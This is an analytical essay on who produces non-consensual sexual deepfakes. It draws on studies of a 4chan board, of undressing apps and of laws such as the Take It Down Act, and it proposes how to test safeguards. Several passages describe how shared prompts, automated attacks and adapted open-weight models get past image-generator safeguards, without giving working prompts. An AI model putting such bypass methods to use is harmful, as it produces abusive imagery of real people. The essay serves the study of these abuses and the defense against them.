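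Better tools could explain much of the growth. Image and video generators improved quickly during 2025, which would increase posts about AI fakes but not the ordinary pornography used for comparison. The timing also fits poorly with the Act as the cause, because Website A began to diverge from its comparison in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The 4chan board had been offline for 11 days in April, which complicates its baseline, and there were too few comparison boards for the result to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

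People who post on these forums are also more committed than someone who types one request into ChatGPT and gets a refusal. Even if they move elsewhere when a site closes, users who are only curious may not.

In the invented example, if the safeguard cut the success rate to 5 percent, about 86,000 of the 100,000 people who tried would get nothing. If one in ten of them went to an undressing app and made three pictures there, they would produce about 26,000 images, more than the 15,000 from the service itself. Even counting the app's images, cutting the success rate from 80 to 5 percent would prevent about 199,000 images. Whether displacement would cancel the benefit depends as much on how many pictures people make on the app as on how many people move there. At three pictures each, nearly nine in ten refused users would have to move to cancel it, but at ten pictures each, about one in four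 would be enough.

The threat of punishment might stop people whom a refusal doesn't. In an earlier survey, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) found that people in countries with specific laws still reported making or sharing such images, and concluded that the laws were an inadequate deterrent. The finding alone can't support that conclusion, because no law stops everyone. We would also need to know how many people would have made or shared the images without the laws.

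Enforcement has also been too rare to test deterrence properly. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* describes interviews in Australia with ten people who had committed this kind of abuse, none of whom had faced legal consequences. That sample may understate enforcement, since people imprisoned for the abuse would have been harder to recruit, but 15 victims interviewed for the same research also described little or no recourse, even after going to the police.

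### Who produces the pictures on 4chan?

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied the same 4chan board from January 27 to March 8, 2026. They collected 80,366 posts and used automated detectors to identify 15,902 images and 8,203 videos as sexual fakes. Of these 24,105 items, 55.8 percent targeted ordinary people rather than celebrities.

Sixty-one users posted at least five of these items each under a consistent name. Together they posted 4,981 in 41 days, an average of about 82 each. The most prolific user posted 780, and the top ten posted nearly two-thirds of the group's total. The invented figure of 100 images per skilled person is therefore reasonable for several weeks but probably too low for a year.

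Cui and colleagues describe a community that depends on this small group, but their counts don't establish that. The 61 users account for only 21 percent of the items. About 91 percent of all posts on the board were anonymous, so the other 19,000 items could have come from thousands of occasional makers or from a few dozen prolific ones. Those two possibilities support opposite answers to the question of who produces most of the material.

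The study gives firmer support to the premise that skilled people don't depend on commercial services. A commercial detector attributed 42.4 percent of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 percent to Flux, and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, all of which are open-weight models. The researchers noticed only a few cases of someone bypassing the restrictions of a general-purpose service. According to Cui and colleagues, *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026), which draws on accounts from makers of sexual AI content, also suggests that such bypasses are possible.

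These shares are only estimates from the detector, and they leave out the 2,363 photographs in which AI had only removed a person's clothes, because the detector often misclassified those as real. Casual users ask chatbots for exactly this kind of edit, so the shares may understate the role of commercial services.

The board averaged about 590 items a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualized images in 11 days implies that Grok posted about 590 every three minutes. Most of the board's items were much more explicit, and the board is only one of many places where people exchange such material, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 400 to one. When a large commercial service lacks an effective safeguard, its casual users can easily produce more pictures than a busy forum of enthusiasts, although the pictures may be milder.

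### How skill reaches people who have none

Many fakes on 4chan involve both a casual user, who supplies a photograph, and a skilled one, who makes the fake. The comparison so far has assigned each picture to only one of these groups. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests and matched 22.6 percent of them to a fake of the same person in the same thread. Three-quarters of the requests were for fakes of people who aren't celebrities. In the posts that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read, users often described the people in the requests as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

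A person with no skill therefore has a better than one in five chance of getting a picture by asking strangers. The true rate may be higher, since the face-matching software misses unclear faces and pictures that users send privately. It may also be lower, because the method counts any matching fake in the thread, even one made for another reason. Either way, a refusal from ChatGPT is little obstacle to someone who knows about the board and is willing to post there.

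Providers, the people who fulfil requests, also influence how many arrive. Active providers had created the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. Some providers accept only pictures of ordinary people, and some ask for the target's name and relationship to the requester. One skilled person can thus encourage dozens of unskilled people to choose a victim, and can make the picture more dangerous by attaching the victim's identity to it.

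Seventeen of the 61 active providers also taught others how to make such images, so some casual users may become skilled adversaries. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes the same process after the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, when communities formed within months to share ways around its safety measures and distribute versions adapted for explicit content.

More people can use a skilled developer's methods through undressing apps than through lessons. The developer adapts a model once and puts it on a web page, where anyone can upload a photograph and get a fake nude within minutes. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) trace these apps back to DeepNude, which had more than 95,000 active users in 2019. 404 Media reports a count of 410,592 social media mentions of such tools between June 2020 and July 2025, more than 70 percent of them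 on X. Many came from accounts that looked like bots, so the count measures advertising better than interest.

Ding and colleagues place the apps in a larger system of 11 kinds of technology. Some, such as training data, models and apps, help people create the images. Others, such as search engines, app stores and forums, help people find or distribute them, and payment processors help the makers earn money. On this view, the skill of the person who wants an image hardly matters, because other people have already done the difficult work. The researchers compiled the map from more than a hundred sources but didn't measure how many images depend on each technology, so it doesn't show which ones matter most.

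Shared prompts have a similar effect inside commercial services. In the earlier example, casual users make 300,000 tries and 5 percent succeed, producing 15,000 images. If a skilled person posts a prompt that works half the time, and a tenth of all tries use it, the total rises to 28,500. If every try used it, the total would be 150,000. The extra 135,000 images would exceed everything the 1,000 skilled people in the example made for themselves, even if the person who posted the prompt never made another picture.

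It is hard to say whether to attribute those extra images to the casual users who made them or to the skilled person who found the prompt. The distinction between the two groups is useful for describing how someone got a picture, but much less useful for dividing responsibility or predicting what a safeguard will prevent. Someone who gets a fake from a 4chan provider is not a casual user of a generator, because they never use one.

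### Counts that don't identify the maker

Official counts show that AI-generated abuse has grown but give little information about who makes it. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual exploitation, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. The number of reports isn't the number of images or offenders, and some of the increase may come from companies looking harder. In a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* found that more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse involved AI.

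Neither number shows which tool was used or how skilled the user was. A picture from a chatbot and one from an adapted open-weight model both count as AI-generated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the harms are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited.

Investigators often can't tell from a generated image who made it. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares a real intimate recording with a generated one. A real recording may show the offender's tattoos or apartment, and few people could have made it. A fake may contain no clues to its maker, who could be anyone with a few photographs from social media. Generation does leave new traces, such as image files on a phone or records at an online service, but investigators usually need a suspect before they can find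 them.

A casual user who makes a fake image with a commercial service leaves requests and account details with the company, while a skilled person who runs a model at home leaves records only on their own computer. The threat of being identified should therefore deter casual users more.

### Test each kind of access separately

A single success rate can't describe how well a service resists both casual users and skilled adversaries. Suppose one generator produces a violating image for 1 percent of casual users and 40 percent of automated attacks, while another does so for 20 percent of each. Their averages are almost identical, but the first resists casual users far better. For a service with millions of users, that difference may matter more than resistance to automated attacks that few people could run.

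Researchers who want to know how easily casual users can bypass safeguards should report the share of untrained people who get a prohibited image from the ordinary app. To measure resistance to automated attacks, they should report how many requests the program could send, how many it needed for its first success, and how often it succeeded afterwards. The results of Kharlapenko and colleagues' automated attack help measure that resistance, but they are relevant to casual users only if the attack's prompts spread.

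A company could test that too by privately giving untrained people the prompts that an automated attack discovers and seeing how many still work after small changes in wording. It could also measure how long a newly posted prompt keeps working. If the company blocks the prompt within an hour, few people will have had time to copy it, but in a month it could reach almost anyone who wanted it.

Open-weight models need a different test, one that checks whether the model can produce forbidden content at all and, if it can't, how much work it takes to adapt it to do so. Cui and colleagues recommend that developers test for harmful adaptation before release. The developers of Wan reportedly filtered sexual material from its training data, yet users could still adapt the model to make it. Testing before release would at least have shown how easily users could do this.

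### Which laws reach which people?

The Take It Down Act applies to both casual and skilled users, but mainly when they publish an image. Someone who makes a fake intimate image of a coworker and keeps it on a phone has probably not broken this law, whatever tool they used. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images after a complaint, but it gave them until May 2026 to set up a process for this. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end in September 2025, which is too early to show whether removal works.

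In Britain, creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent is now itself an offence, as Paul notes, and the government meant the law to cover requesting one too. Covering requests matters on a board where most participants ask for images rather than make them. These offences are still hard to detect, because few people learn of a picture that its maker never shares. In the British survey, only about half of those who knew that someone had used their identity in a sexual or intimate deepfake had told the police. Embarrassment was one of the most common reasons for not reporting it.

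Ding and colleagues found that several US state laws criminalize creating an intimate image with AI without clearly defining who the creator is. When a 4chan user posts a photograph and a stranger makes the fake, the creator could be the stranger, the user who requested it, or conceivably the developer who adapted the model. A law written for one casual user with a chatbot may not fit an image that several people helped make.

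Rules aimed at suppliers avoid some of these difficulties. The European Union's new ban on undressing tools targets businesses that sell them to people who lack the skill to make such images themselves. The ban should be most effective against apps that depend on advertising, app stores and payments, because they need casual users to find them and so can't easily hide. Britain's Online Safety Act puts duties on websites that host illegal content, and the regulator has sent formal information requests to 4chan and Website B.

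A model is hard to recall under any of these rules once people have downloaded it. Cui and colleagues followed links from 4chan to 1,451 adapted models that their publishers described as explicit. Nearly all were available from a single archive, and 63 percent of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once. Closing the archive would remove the main public source, but a replacement might soon appear, as MrDeepfakes did a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018.
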